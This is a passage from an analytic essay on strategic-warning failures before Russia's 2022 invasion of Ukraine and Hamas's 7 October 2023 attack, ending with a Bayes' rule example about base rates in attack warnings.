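| | Would Russia attack? | On what scale? | How would it go? |
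|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | Probably | Several fronts at once, including Kyiv | Kyiv would fall within days |
| France | Unlikely | A limited incursion at most | At first: the force was too small to take the country. From January: Russia could control it in days, but at great cost |
| Germany | Unlikely, because the troops were there to apply pressure | Not a full-scale war | The cost to Russia would be too high |
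| Ukraine's leadership | Zelensky doubted it | Mainly in Donbas | The troops north of Kyiv could not take it |
| Russia's own services | Few officials knew | Few officials knew | Ukraine would hardly resist |
| What happened | Russia attacked | Several fronts at once, including Kyiv | Russia failed to take Kyiv and left the area by early April |

### The evidence in Washington

Russia first massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021. American officials took this for intimidation, or at most preparation for a limited attack, and the White House thought a summit in June had calmed things down. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a US Army War College study, describes how that view changed. In September, American military analysts noticed that Russia's annual exercise was unusually large and involved a different mix of forces. Afterwards, some of the units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of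 ammunition instead of going home.

In mid-October 2021 President Joe Biden's advisers described the Russian plan to him in detail, using intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. Two forces would come from the north and take Kyiv within a few days. A third would advance west to the Dnieper river, and a fourth would come out of Crimea. Russian military intelligence would kill Zelensky, and Moscow would install a friendly government. Some American officials still thought the build-up was a bluff, but British intelligence agreed that Russia was likely to attack.

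As in 1941, the troops alone could not show whether this was a bluff, but the Americans also had evidence that was harder to explain that way. Russia was recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to run the country under occupation, which it had no need to do if it only wanted concessions from the government. In January it moved blood supplies towards the border, although blood keeps for only a few weeks and an army on exercise needs little of it. Neither sign was conclusive by itself. French officials, for example, feared that Russia would bring Zelensky down from within, which would also have required collaborators.

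American officials also started from a different question. French and German officials asked why Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, would start a war so damaging to Russia, while the Americans asked, in effect, why he wouldn't. In early November William Burns, the CIA director, flew to Moscow to warn Putin of the consequences, but had to speak to him by phone because Putin was isolating on the Black Sea coast during the COVID-19 pandemic. Burns left convinced that Putin thought he was losing his chance to control Ukraine. Jones lists reasons Putin had to think he could get away with an attack: Germany was changing chancellors, the French president faced an election, Europe depended on Russian gas, and Russia had built up financial reserves to help it withstand sanctions.

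Burns thought Putin had already decided to invade, but in December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that, according to the intelligence, Putin had not. The plan was a secret that the Americans had discovered, but whether Putin would carry it out may still have been a mystery. Biden did not say he was convinced that Putin had decided until the week before the invasion.

American forecasts of the date were less accurate. Officials expected an attack around 20 January and then around 16 February, but no attack came either time. Missed dates had discredited later warnings in 1941 and 1973. This time the Russian force stayed in place and kept growing, and American officials continued to warn of an attack.

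### Why Paris and Berlin disagreed

French military intelligence had recorded the Russian deployments that Washington was reporting, according to officials interviewed for *Diplomacy at All Costs* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025), the French chapter of the Dutch study *Blinded by Bias*. But French intelligence could not find out independently what Russia intended to do with the troops.

French analysts judged the force too small to overrun a country as big as Ukraine, let alone occupy it. They also thought Putin had easier ways to get what he wanted, such as economic pressure and subversion. France had spent years mediating between Russia and Ukraine over Donbas, so its officials tended to see the troops as a way of extracting concessions in those talks. When the French military held war games about a possible attack, the civilian experts who took part thought a large invasion very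 unlikely. They also said Russia could not install a puppet government in Kyiv.

In January new American and British intelligence showed that the Russian force had what it needed for a major offensive. The French then reversed their military assessment and concluded that Russia could control all of Ukraine within days. They still thought the war would be too damaging for Putin. French military intelligence did not accept that the attack was coming until the evening before it began.

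German officials reasoned in much the same way, according to *A Friendship Betrayed* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025), the German chapter of the study. One recalled the general view that Putin looked ready to attack "but he has to be crazy to do it". Germany bought more than half of its natural gas from Russia, and its governments had long believed that trade would make Russia a more responsible partner. Chancellor Olaf Scholz returned from Moscow in mid-February believing he had assurances that the troops would withdraw. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly told Burns that there would be no invasion. Kahl was in Kyiv when the invasion started, and special forces had to get him out.

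Much of the military reasoning behind these forecasts was sound. The historian Hew Strachan, in a foreword reprinted in NIPP's *Documentation 4.4* (2024), writes that 175,000 men were too few for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. He adds that much of the land around Kyiv was waterlogged forest, unsuitable for tanks. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, said his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost". By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead.

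French and German officials had good reasons to think that an invasion would be a disaster for Russia, but they were wrong to conclude from this that Putin would not order one. Their conclusion followed only if Putin also expected a disaster, and he expected a short war against a weak opponent. There was some public evidence of his beliefs in a long essay he published in July 2021, which argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one nation. A senior German official remembered thinking that it was "historical nonsense". That was a fair criticism of the history, but it was no reason to doubt that Putin believed what he wrote.

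The Americans overestimated Russian strength, and that mistake may have helped them predict the invasion. Analysts who correctly judged that Putin's force was too small had a reason to doubt he would attack, but the Americans expected Kyiv to fall within days and so had less reason for doubt. This can't be the whole explanation, because in January the French also came to expect a quick Russian victory but still doubted that Putin would attack.

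### Hidden sources and the memory of Iraq

In mid-November Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, went to Brussels to brief the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members. Those from Britain, Canada and the Baltic states accepted her evidence, but several others were sceptical. Haines also met the alliance's intelligence chiefs. Some of them "dismissed the idea of an invasion out of hand", according to Shaun Walker's Guardian investigation of February 2026 (quoted by Jones), which drew on more than 100 interviews.

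The sceptical allies asked for more proof. The United States and Britain supplied some, but the Americans held back much of the raw material because a leak could have exposed their sources. The allies could count the tanks themselves, but they had to take the most important part of the warning, the claim about Putin's plans, on trust because they didn't know where it came from. Stalin had the same problem in judging Churchill's warning.

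After about a month the two sides agreed to set aside their disagreement about the intelligence and start planning in case the Americans were right. This was sensible, since preparing sanctions would do little harm if there was no war. Germany's preparations were mostly economic, and it suspended approval of Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia, only two days before the invasion.

French officials give different accounts of how much the memory of Iraq mattered. One high-ranking officer told Sweijs and colleagues that the French suspected the Americans of lying about how precise their intelligence was and of trying to push France into aggressive action. Other officials attributed the French view to the size of the Russian force and the expected cost of the war, as Burkhard did. French intelligence had also concentrated on terrorism in Africa for years, which weakened its knowledge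 of Russia. Some officials found it odd that Washington was so sure of a war while ruling out sending troops to fight in it.

Iraq probably made the French less willing to listen to American warnings, but their belief that the war would be irrational seems to have mattered more. By January they had accepted much of the American case about Russian capabilities, and they still did not believe that Putin would fight such an expensive war. Distrust of the Americans could also affect only the claims that France had no way to check. Iraq is a convenient explanation for people who were wrong in 2022, because it moves some of the blame to Washington.

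### Two opinions in Kyiv

Ukraine's military intelligence largely agreed with the Americans. On 20 November its head, Kyrylo Budanov, said that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February. Zelensky heard this from both his own service and Washington but remained sceptical.

Zelensky also had reasons to sound calmer than he was. Fear of war was already damaging the economy, and he worried that people would flee and that full mobilization would give Putin an excuse to attack. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging". So his public statements are weak evidence of what he expected, although he later said that his government had taken the build-up for a threat.

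Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in Donbas. They thought the troops to the north were a diversion, because there were too few of them to capture Kyiv and the ground was bad. They were right that those troops could not take the city, but Ukraine had left the north so thinly defended that the Russians initially outnumbered the defenders there by about 12 to 1. The Russians also achieved surprise at Hostomel, an airport just outside Kyiv where they planned to land troops, even though Burns had told Zelensky about that part of the plan in Kyiv on 12 January.

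### Warning in public

The United States also published some of its intelligence, which was unusual during a crisis. It wanted to unite its allies, make it harder for Russia to invent a pretext, and perhaps deter Putin. Officials from several departments proposed information to release. The intelligence agencies then decided what was safe to publish and always withheld the source.

The first release was a planned leak to the Washington Post, which reported on 3 December that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 14 January the Pentagon said Russia had sent operatives to stage a fake attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine. On 3 February the State Department described a Russian plan to film a fake massacre, with actors as mourners and Turkish-made drones as props.

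Commercial satellite images and social media posts let outsiders confirm the troop movements, but not the plots. If a fake attack never took place, nobody outside the intelligence services could tell whether the publicity had prevented it or Russia had never planned it. The releases did not deter Putin from invading. Jones thinks they were better at shaping opinion abroad, and warns that each one also gave Russia a hint about where to look for leaks.

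### Better sources or better judgement?

The comparison cannot show how much of the American and British success came from good reasoning, because both countries had intelligence from intercepts and human sources that the French and Germans never saw. Perhaps French analysts with the full American file would have reached the same conclusion as the Americans in October 2021.

Disagreements within a single government are more informative, because the people who disagreed shared more of the evidence. There were sceptics in Washington as well as in Kyiv, so the secret material did not persuade everyone who saw it. But it is hard to learn much about judgement alone from Zelensky's position, because he also had to keep the country running, while his intelligence officers only had to assess the threat accurately.

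The invasion is only one event, and a service that always expected the worst from Russia would have been right about it too. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, correctly reported that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February, but Estonia has always had more reason than France to fear Russia. The American record is somewhat stronger evidence of good judgement, because the Americans thought in April 2021 that Russia was mainly trying to intimidate Ukraine and changed their minds in the autumn when the evidence changed.

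The explanations for the French and German mistakes mostly come from officials who spoke with hindsight, after the invasion. The German chapter also depends heavily on one anonymous official.

### What Putin's services told him

Russia misjudged Ukraine more badly than any Western government did, even though it had excellent access. Its security service, the FSB, had penetrated Ukraine's security service so deeply that when the CIA began working with the Ukrainians after 2014, it helped them set up a separate directorate with newly recruited officers.

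Before the invasion, Russian intelligence studied political attitudes in Ukraine. The findings, which the Royal United Services Institute in London later described, seemed to show discontent with the political order. Putin apparently took this to confirm that Ukrainians would not fight for their state. But people who dislike their president may still resist a foreign army, and an invasion can quickly change the opinions a survey has measured. Pro-Russian Ukrainians living in Moscow may also have encouraged him, since they had strong reasons to want an early invasion.

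Experience also supported Putin's view. Ukraine had given up Crimea almost without fighting in 2014, and Western governments had reacted mildly then and after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. But by 2022 the Ukrainian army had spent eight years fighting in Donbas and training with American, British and Canadian instructors.

Few Russians had a chance to point this out, because few knew about the plan. In February American analysts were puzzled to find that Moscow had not told the field commanders who would have to carry it out. Troops were arriving near the border without realizing they were probably about to fight. One French officer thought that some of the Russian diplomats who denied any plan to invade had believed what they were saying.

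This secrecy made the denials more convincing, but it also kept the plan from people who might have found its faults, such as the army having too few supplies for an operation of more than four days. It did not keep the plan from the Americans, who had known its outline since October and understood it better than many of the Russian officers involved.

Russian military practice made criticism even less likely. In NATO armies, the staff usually develops several plans and compares them before the commander chooses one. A Russian commander is supposed to know the right plan already, and the staff works out how to carry it out. Nobody is responsible for pointing out when the commander's decision rests on a false belief about the enemy.

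Disagreeing with Putin was also dangerous. Shortly before the invasion, Russian television showed him humiliating Sergey Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, until Naryshkin agreed that Russia should recognize the two separatist republics in Donbas. Jeremy Fleming, who then ran Britain's signals intelligence agency, believed nobody around Putin dared question his orders.

In April 2022 Christo Grozev of Bellingcat, a group of investigative researchers, reported that Putin had dismissed more than 150 intelligence officers for sending him overly optimistic information about Ukraine. The dismissals suggest that their reports had been too hopeful, but Putin may also have wanted someone to blame for the failure of his plan. The intelligence scholars David Gioe and Huw Dylan wrote in the Washington Post that either Putin had ignored his advisers or he had created conditions in which they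 told him only what he wanted to hear. The second explanation seems more likely, given how he treated Naryshkin in public, but it is hard to be sure without seeing the reports. Stalin's officials had also bent their conclusions to suit him, although he wanted to hear that war was not coming, while Putin wanted to hear that it would be easy.

The army's behaviour shows how far the belief in an easy war had spread. Soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. Commanders limited artillery and air strikes to avoid damaging a country they expected to control within days. They also sent airborne troops to Hostomel before destroying Ukraine's air defences, and the units that landed suffered crippling losses.

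### The expected fall of Kyiv

The American and British governments understood Putin's plan and largely shared his belief that it would work. Biden's advisers told him in October 2021 that the Ukrainians would resist, but still expected Kyiv to fall. American officials estimated that an invasion would kill 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers, 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and up to 50,000 civilians. When the invasion began, they reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky.

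In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien treat forecasts of the war as a major failure of analysis. They argue that experts greatly overestimated the Russian army and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting, and they find the experts' certainty as remarkable as the mistake. They mainly criticize specialists outside government, but officials were making much the same forecast.

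In his foreword to this study, Strachan blames part of the error on counting troops and equipment. Russia had a reported 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. These precise, easily compared figures drew attention away from morale, which is harder to measure and compare. They also included forces that Russia never sent to the border. Analysts then assumed that Russia would use its aircraft as the Americans had in Iraq in 2003, with massive strikes at the start. Russia's recent successes in Crimea and Syria made its army look better than it was, because neither campaign had tested it in a large war against a determined opponent.

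Western governments had also put much more effort into studying Russia than Ukraine. The CIA had paid for 12 secret bases near the Russian border, where Ukrainian officers intercepted Russian communications. From these, the Americans learned a great deal about the Russian army but little about the Ukrainian one. According to the foreword that NIPP reprinted, British officers training Ukrainian troops reported what they saw, but their reports went into a separate file on defence cooperation and did not reach higher levels. Britain had therefore collected some of the evidence it needed but failed to use it.

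General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence service, later admitted that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment". His doubts may have come from Afghanistan, where the army the Americans had trained for years collapsed in August 2021. If so, analysts were correcting for their last mistake, as they had with Iraq's weapons.

Some writers are more forgiving. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), a response to the study, points out that wars are inherently hard to predict. Bettina Renz, a specialist on the Russian military, makes a similar argument. Nobody had seen this army fight a war this large, and the battle for Hostomel might have gone differently. But if the outcome was hard to predict, forecasters should have been less confident that Kyiv would fall within days.

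Cohen and O'Brien argue that the forecast also restricted military aid to Ukraine before the invasion, because weapons seemed pointless if the war would end before Ukraine could use them. Some governments later held back advanced weapons partly for the same reason. A French officer told Sweijs and colleagues that France had not considered sending weapons because it expected Russia to win easily.

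Governments had other reasons for caution. French officials feared that weapons would give Putin an excuse to invade. Germany had a policy of not arming countries at war, so it sent 5,000 helmets and blocked Ukraine's purchase of anti-drone rifles through NATO. Britain and the United States did send weapons, including British anti-tank missiles that proved important in the first weeks. Their correct forecast of the invasion had strengthened the case for sending weapons, but they misjudged how the invasion would turn out, which limited what they were willing to send.

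## Hamas's attack on Israel, October 7, 2023

At about 6:30 a.m. on Saturday, 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The attack came on a Jewish holiday, fifty years and a day after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack of 1973. Israeli officers had studied the 1973 attack throughout their careers, and they already had a copy of Hamas's plan for this one.

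### Jericho Wall

The Israeli army called the plan "Jericho Wall". Sources disagree about when Israel obtained it because there were two versions. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence received an outline in 2018 and a detailed operational version in May 2022. Krämer (2025), in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*, writes that Military Intelligence did not know of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered using it during an 11-day war. This seems to conflict with the 2018 date, but it probably means that Military Intelligence did not yet have the detailed version or did not know that Hamas was thinking of acting on it.

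The later version was about 40 pages long. According to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), it called for Hamas to attack on a Sabbath or a Jewish holiday, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then storm army bases and farming communities. The real attack followed this plan closely. But the plan gave no date, and there are more than fifty Sabbaths and Jewish holidays a year.

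In May 2022 the heads of Military Intelligence and of Southern Command, which covers Gaza, were briefed on the plan. In July the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guards the border, told senior commanders that it was the gravest threat Israel's defenders faced. But General Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023 and had led both Military Intelligence and Southern Command, says he first heard of the plan about two weeks after the attack. Some officers who read the 2022 version did not know about the 2018 one, so they could not tell that Hamas had been working on the idea for years. Ynetnews reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned of the plan in 2018, but Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, found no evidence that political leaders knew about it.

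Most senior officers who discussed the plan, Jericho Wall, thought it was a guide to building up Hamas's forces and that Hamas could not yet carry it out. Southern Command's worst case was a surprise raid by several dozen men at six to eight points. Jericho Wall described a far bigger attack, and officers treated the difference as a reason to doubt the plan, when it could have been a reason to revise the worst case. A summary of a Southern Command conference in November 2022 had about 60 pages, one of which covered a large above-ground attack and called it a "raid". On October 7, Hamas broke through at 117 points by Ynetnews's count, while DW reports more than 60 attack routes.

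There were sensible reasons to doubt that Hamas would attack. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drew up the plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. His superiors removed him from his post. Any Israeli analyst who thought the attack would be ruinous for Hamas therefore agreed with its planner. Stalin had made a similar judgement about Hitler, and the French about Putin, and they too were wrong about what the other leader would do.

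### The sergeant's warnings

Only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, called V in press accounts, served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Military Intelligence. In July 2023 she reported that several battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were training twice a week to seize Israeli communities. "This is preparation for the real thing," she wrote. A lieutenant colonel in intelligence replied, "It sounds imaginary to me."

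She tried again in late September or early October, in an email to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others. She argued that Hamas had practised the attack and was determined to carry it out, so it was "no longer a plan only on paper". She compared her email to the ram's horn that a watchman blows in the Book of Ezekiel when he sees an army coming.

The soldiers who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, had also been reporting drills against mock-ups of a tank and of Israeli observation posts. Their superiors thought the drills were meant to keep Hamas's men fit and their morale up. Hanauer and Connell partly blame the army's low regard for women's work. Jones and Pinfold think this may have played a role but warn against giving it much weight, since senior officers also dismissed the written plan.

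V was right about Hamas's ability and intentions, but she could not say when it would attack. Her evidence therefore supported keeping more troops on the border for months, which is expensive, but not raising an alert on a particular night. An informant in Gaza told Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, that a large attack was planned for the week after Yom Kippur, at the end of September. Shin Bet managers did not pass the report to their superiors, reasoning that "if this really nears implementation, we'll receive additional intelligence".

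### The night of 6 to 7 October

The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found at least five warning signs the night before the attack and an innocent explanation for each, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Public accounts do not list all five clearly. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* names preparations to fire rockets, operatives entering tunnels, and the activation of Israeli SIM cards. The table combines the later reconstruction in Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* with times from Shin Bet's March 2025 inquiry, as summarized in Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025).

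| Time | What Israeli officers saw or did | How they interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. | Shin Bet noticed dozens of newly active SIM cards, some of them Israeli, and told Military Intelligence by WhatsApp | This happened in Gaza every few weeks |
| Later that night | Movements within Hamas, then other unusual activity | Hamas feared an Israeli assassination, or was making routine checks |
| 1 a.m. | Shin Bet reported that Hamas was making emergency preparations | There were also signs of restraint, so Hamas did not want to escalate |
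| About 3 a.m. | Senior officers in Military Intelligence heard about the signs, and the air force received a request for more surveillance | Too little for even the lowest level of alert, but enough to raise readiness slightly |
| 3:03 a.m. | Shin Bet told other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating phone networks | Together with other signs, this could mean an attack |
| 4 a.m. | The only drone over Gaza switched on its camera for the first time that night | Nobody saw the attackers gathering |
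| 4:30 a.m. | Halevi discussed the signs with the head of Southern Command, and Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies | Halevi said that anything was possible; Shin Bet sent a small team in case of an infiltration |

The best-known warning sign became the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza phones. These cards give a more reliable connection inside Israel, which is useful to anyone planning to cross the border. Israel Hayom's *Hundreds of Gaza cellphones switched SIM cards hours before Oct. 7 attack* (February 2024) carried early reports of hundreds of cards. The army and Shin Bet corrected this to several dozen and said that Hamas had used the cards before. Shin Bet's inquiry found that 45 cards came on gradually between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Shin Bet officers discounted them because a similar number had come on during the same period a year earlier.

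That was a reasonable thing to check. A sign that has appeared before without an attack is weaker evidence than a new one, but it is still evidence. The earlier activations also may not have been harmless. Israel learned during the war that Hamas had come close to carrying out Jericho Wall at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. If Hamas had used the cards in rehearsals or in attacks it called off, a real attack would begin with the same activations.

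The other signs were easier to explain as defensive. Details had leaked from an Israeli cabinet meeting about possible assassinations of Hamas leaders, and frightened leaders might well move, enter tunnels and prepare rockets. They would have much less use for phones that worked in Israel, so the defensive theory explained the SIM cards least well. For those, officers relied instead on a precedent from the previous year. The Soviet evacuation in 1973 was similarly hard to explain with a theory that seemed to cover everything else.

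Officers were also reassured that the Nukhba was keeping to its routine. According to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024), the Nukhba's lower ranks received their orders only at about 4 a.m., during prayers at the mosques. Until then, most of them would have behaved normally whether or not an attack was coming.

Halevi and the head of Southern Command left the alert level unchanged for the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, partly because Hamas might notice extra troops and realize that Israel had detected its preparations. The inquiry concluded that the army could have raised readiness without exposing its sources. Commanders recalled some brigade officers but left battalion commanders on leave. These steps might have helped against the small raid they had in mind. Halevi, who had not heard of Jericho Wall, had little reason to imagine anything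 larger.

The inquiry also judged that one authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. This is plausible, but it is easier to see in hindsight, and the inquiry found many reassuring signs that night. Netanyahu's office complained that Shin Bet's chief had not woken the prime minister. The army had sent a summary to the phone of Netanyahu's military secretary, but nobody checked that the secretary had read it.

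### What Israel had stopped listening to

Israel was collecting less intelligence on Gaza than its leaders supposed. In 2021 Military Intelligence reduced the number of Unit 8200 staff working on Gaza and stopped covering it overnight and at weekends, and the attack came early on a Saturday. The unit also stopped intercepting Hamas's hand-held radios because it considered this a waste of effort, and its policy was to monitor senior leaders, not field commanders. In December 2021 the army closed its unit for monitoring Arabic-language social media. Shin Bet had few agents in Gaza, which its inquiry attributed partly to an Israeli operation there that Hamas uncovered in 2018.

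These cuts mattered a great deal on the last day before the attack. By the army's account, dozens of Hamas operatives knew of the plan on Friday afternoon, hundreds by the evening and thousands during the night. A service tracking ordinary fighters would have had a good chance of noticing. The cuts also undermined the Shin Bet managers' reason for setting aside their informant's report, since they were waiting for confirmation from a system that Israel had partly switched off. Zeira had done much the same with the "special means" in 1973.

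Israel had spent $1.5 billion on a border barrier with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled machine guns, which allowed it to keep fewer soldiers there. Hamas had studied the equipment and disabled it at the start of the attack.

In July 2026 Roni Numa, a retired general who leads the army's investigation of Jericho Wall, criticized another kind of reliance on technology. Israel National News's *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes him as shocked to find "very serious people" who believed that speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. He argued that the software supplies only the words, without the interpretation of a listener who knows the language and culture.

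Numa has seen evidence that the public has not, but he made this remark at a museum event, and it was reported second-hand while his investigation was still under way. He did not say how many listeners the army had replaced or name a message that the software had garbled. The remark is good evidence that some officers held this belief but weak evidence that the software contributed to the surprise, particularly since human listeners could not have interpreted radio calls that were never intercepted either. The army's inquiry gives him some support, because it found that researchers knew too little about Hamas's language and culture.

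### The belief that Hamas was deterred

A theory about Hamas lay behind all this, and Israelis soon compared it with the Concept of 1973. According to the theory, Hamas wanted to govern Gaza, valued the money and work permits that came with calm, and feared another war. The army had concluded that the fighting of May 2021 dealt Hamas a severe blow, but Hamas drew the opposite lesson because it had won support in the region without provoking a major ground invasion.

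Zitun reports in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that the Israeli army's inquiry called October 7 a classic failure like Barbarossa, Pearl Harbor and Yom Kippur. The inquiry blamed "an illusion of certainty" and a culture in Military Intelligence that preferred harmony to debate. Krämer reports that the inquiry found nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

Shin Bet's inquiry described related mistakes. The service thought Hamas was trying to stir up violence in the West Bank while keeping Gaza quiet. It also assumed that any major attack would come from several fronts at once rather than from Gaza alone.

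Hamas encouraged these beliefs. It publicly sought a ceasefire while preparing to attack. In the weeks beforehand it revived protests at the border fence, which served as cover for planting explosives. The border was then quiet for the last 24 hours before the attack, and one duty officer had nothing to write in his daily report. Jones and Pinfold think Hamas operatives also probably said on monitored phones what they knew the Israelis expected to hear.

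It is hard to say how much of the calm was deception. The inquiry found that the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the plan for two years because Hamas needed its resources elsewhere. The delay unintentionally made Israel more complacent. As with Stalin, the deception mostly reinforced a belief that Israel already held.

### Did the analysts defer to policy?

Jones and Pinfold accept that officers dismissed good warnings, but they look for the cause in Netanyahu's policy. They argue that he wanted to contain Hamas and leave it in charge of Gaza, because a divided Palestinian leadership made a Palestinian state less likely. Netanyahu denies that he had such a strategy. His office set the priorities for the intelligence services, which then adopted its view that Hamas was contained. On this account, V's superiors ignored her partly because the government and the intelligence services already shared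 that view.

The strongest evidence for this concerns resources. When Hamas attacked, Israel had more than 30 battalions in the West Bank and only two or three around Gaza. Israel had also let Qatar send Gaza money that, according to Shin Bet, paid for weapons. Qatar denies this.

There is less evidence for Uri Bar-Joseph's suggestion, made soon after the attack, that analysts were afraid to contradict the prime minister. During 2023 the head of research at Military Intelligence warned Netanyahu at least twice that conflict with the Palestinians could soon erupt. Shin Bet's chief wrote to him that his plan to weaken the courts, and the protests against it, made war more likely. Halevi said publicly that the dispute endangered Israel's existence. These officers were willing to tell Netanyahu unwelcome things about his main domestic policy, but did not warn him that Hamas was about to attack,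 most likely because they did not believe it.

Intelligence estimates also influenced government policy. In 2022 the head of Military Intelligence, General Aharon Haliva, said publicly that he expected five years of quiet after the 2021 fighting. Ten days before the attack, Netanyahu, his defence minister and the heads of the army and Shin Bet agreed that Hamas did not want to escalate. Politicians could cite such estimates to justify their policy, and under that policy analysts had little reason to re-examine them. Government policy probably does more to explain why Israel watched Gaza so little than why officers who had read Hamas's attack plan thought the group could not carry it out.

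### The safeguards of 1973

The safeguards that Israel adopted after 1973 did not prevent the mistake. Shin Bet could now send its own estimates to political leaders, but it held much the same view of Hamas as Military Intelligence did.

Israel's Channel 12 reported that the head of the Devil's Advocate unit warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. His warnings had little effect, perhaps because his job was to disagree.

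Southern Command also set up "red teams", groups of officers assigned to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. The teams examined whether Hamas wanted to escalate, but they misjudged its intentions. At the end of September they reported that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want to escalate. Their further conclusions were due in November.

Jones and Pinfold describe two other reforms that governments never carried out. One, proposed after the mistake about Iraq's weapons, would have turned Unit 8200 into a civilian agency. The other would have created a joint centre for assessing intelligence. After its war with the Lebanese group Hezbollah in 2006, Israel concentrated on giving its forces precise targets in real time. It became extremely good at this, and in September 2024 it killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Jones and Pinfold argue that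 this focus on targeting also took attention away from the slower work of strategic warning.

### The missing state inquiry

More than three years after the Hamas attack, Israel still has no equivalent of the Agranat Commission, which published its first findings within six months of the 1973 war. The army and Shin Bet investigated themselves, and Numa's mandate does not cover politicians. Netanyahu's government preferred an inquiry with members appointed by politicians, and a bill to create one passed its first reading in July 2026 (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

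After the October 2026 election, a new majority in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, advanced a bill for an independent state commission of inquiry. The bill passed by 65 votes to 50 on 25 November. This was a preliminary reading, with three more to come, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*, though some headlines called it a first reading. The commission would have five members and cover events from August 2014 to January 2026. It would have to publish an interim report within a year, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

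On 4 December Netanyahu, by then a caretaker prime minister, offered for the first time to accept a state commission. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026) reports that his offer was conditional on a unity government with his rival Gadi Eisenkot and on both sides agreeing on the judge who would lead the inquiry. Until a commission can question ministers and read their papers, the claim that analysts deferred to government policy will remain harder to test than the claims about the analysts' own errors.

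## What a perfect reasoner would have concluded

The analysts in the six cases made avoidable mistakes, so we cannot tell from their record how often a flawless analyst would have failed. An invented case is more useful here because we can set every probability in advance. Even an analyst who weighed all the evidence correctly would miss some attacks, because attacks are rare and a rare event can remain unlikely even after a fairly good warning sign.

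### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule, which the clergyman Thomas Bayes worked out in the eighteenth century, gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. During the Cold War the CIA tested it on warnings of war. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the version that the agency's analysts used:

R = P × L

P is the odds of an attack before the evidence arrives, and R is the odds afterwards. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a probability of one in five means odds of 1 to 4. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. If troops are twice as likely to move to the border before an attack as at other times, news that they have moved doubles the odds. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and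 should not change the odds, however alarming it looks.

In the earlier example, a southern state watches its northern neighbour across a river. Suppose the north attacks in about one week in 1,000, or once every 19 years. The south has learned to look for bridging units moving towards the river while army radio traffic increases. This pattern appears in 90% of the weeks before an attack and in 2% of other weeks.

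The odds of an attack start at 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 2, or 45, so the pattern raises the odds to 45 to 999, a probability of about 4.3%.

In 10,000 weeks the north attacks ten times, and the pattern appears before nine of those attacks. It also appears in about 200 of the 9,990 quiet weeks. So the south sees the pattern about 209 times, and an attack follows only nine times. If the south raised the alarm each time, it would have about 22 false alarms for every attack it caught.

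The chance of an attack when the pattern appears depends partly on the base rate of attacks. An analyst who knows that the pattern precedes 90% of attacks may ignore the base rate and think that the pattern makes an attack 90% likely, which confuses the chance of the pattern given an attack with the chance of an attack given the pattern.

But a low base rate can also make a useless source look good. INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, by Azar Gat, repeats an illustration from Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli Military Intelligence in 1973. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace, and the blue one is right for thousands of days in a row. Each parrot says the same thing whether or not war is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a reasoner using Bayes' rule would ignore both. The blue parrot has a good record only because war is rare. The bridging pattern is usually a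 false alarm, but it gives the south far more information than the blue parrot could.

### When to raise the alert

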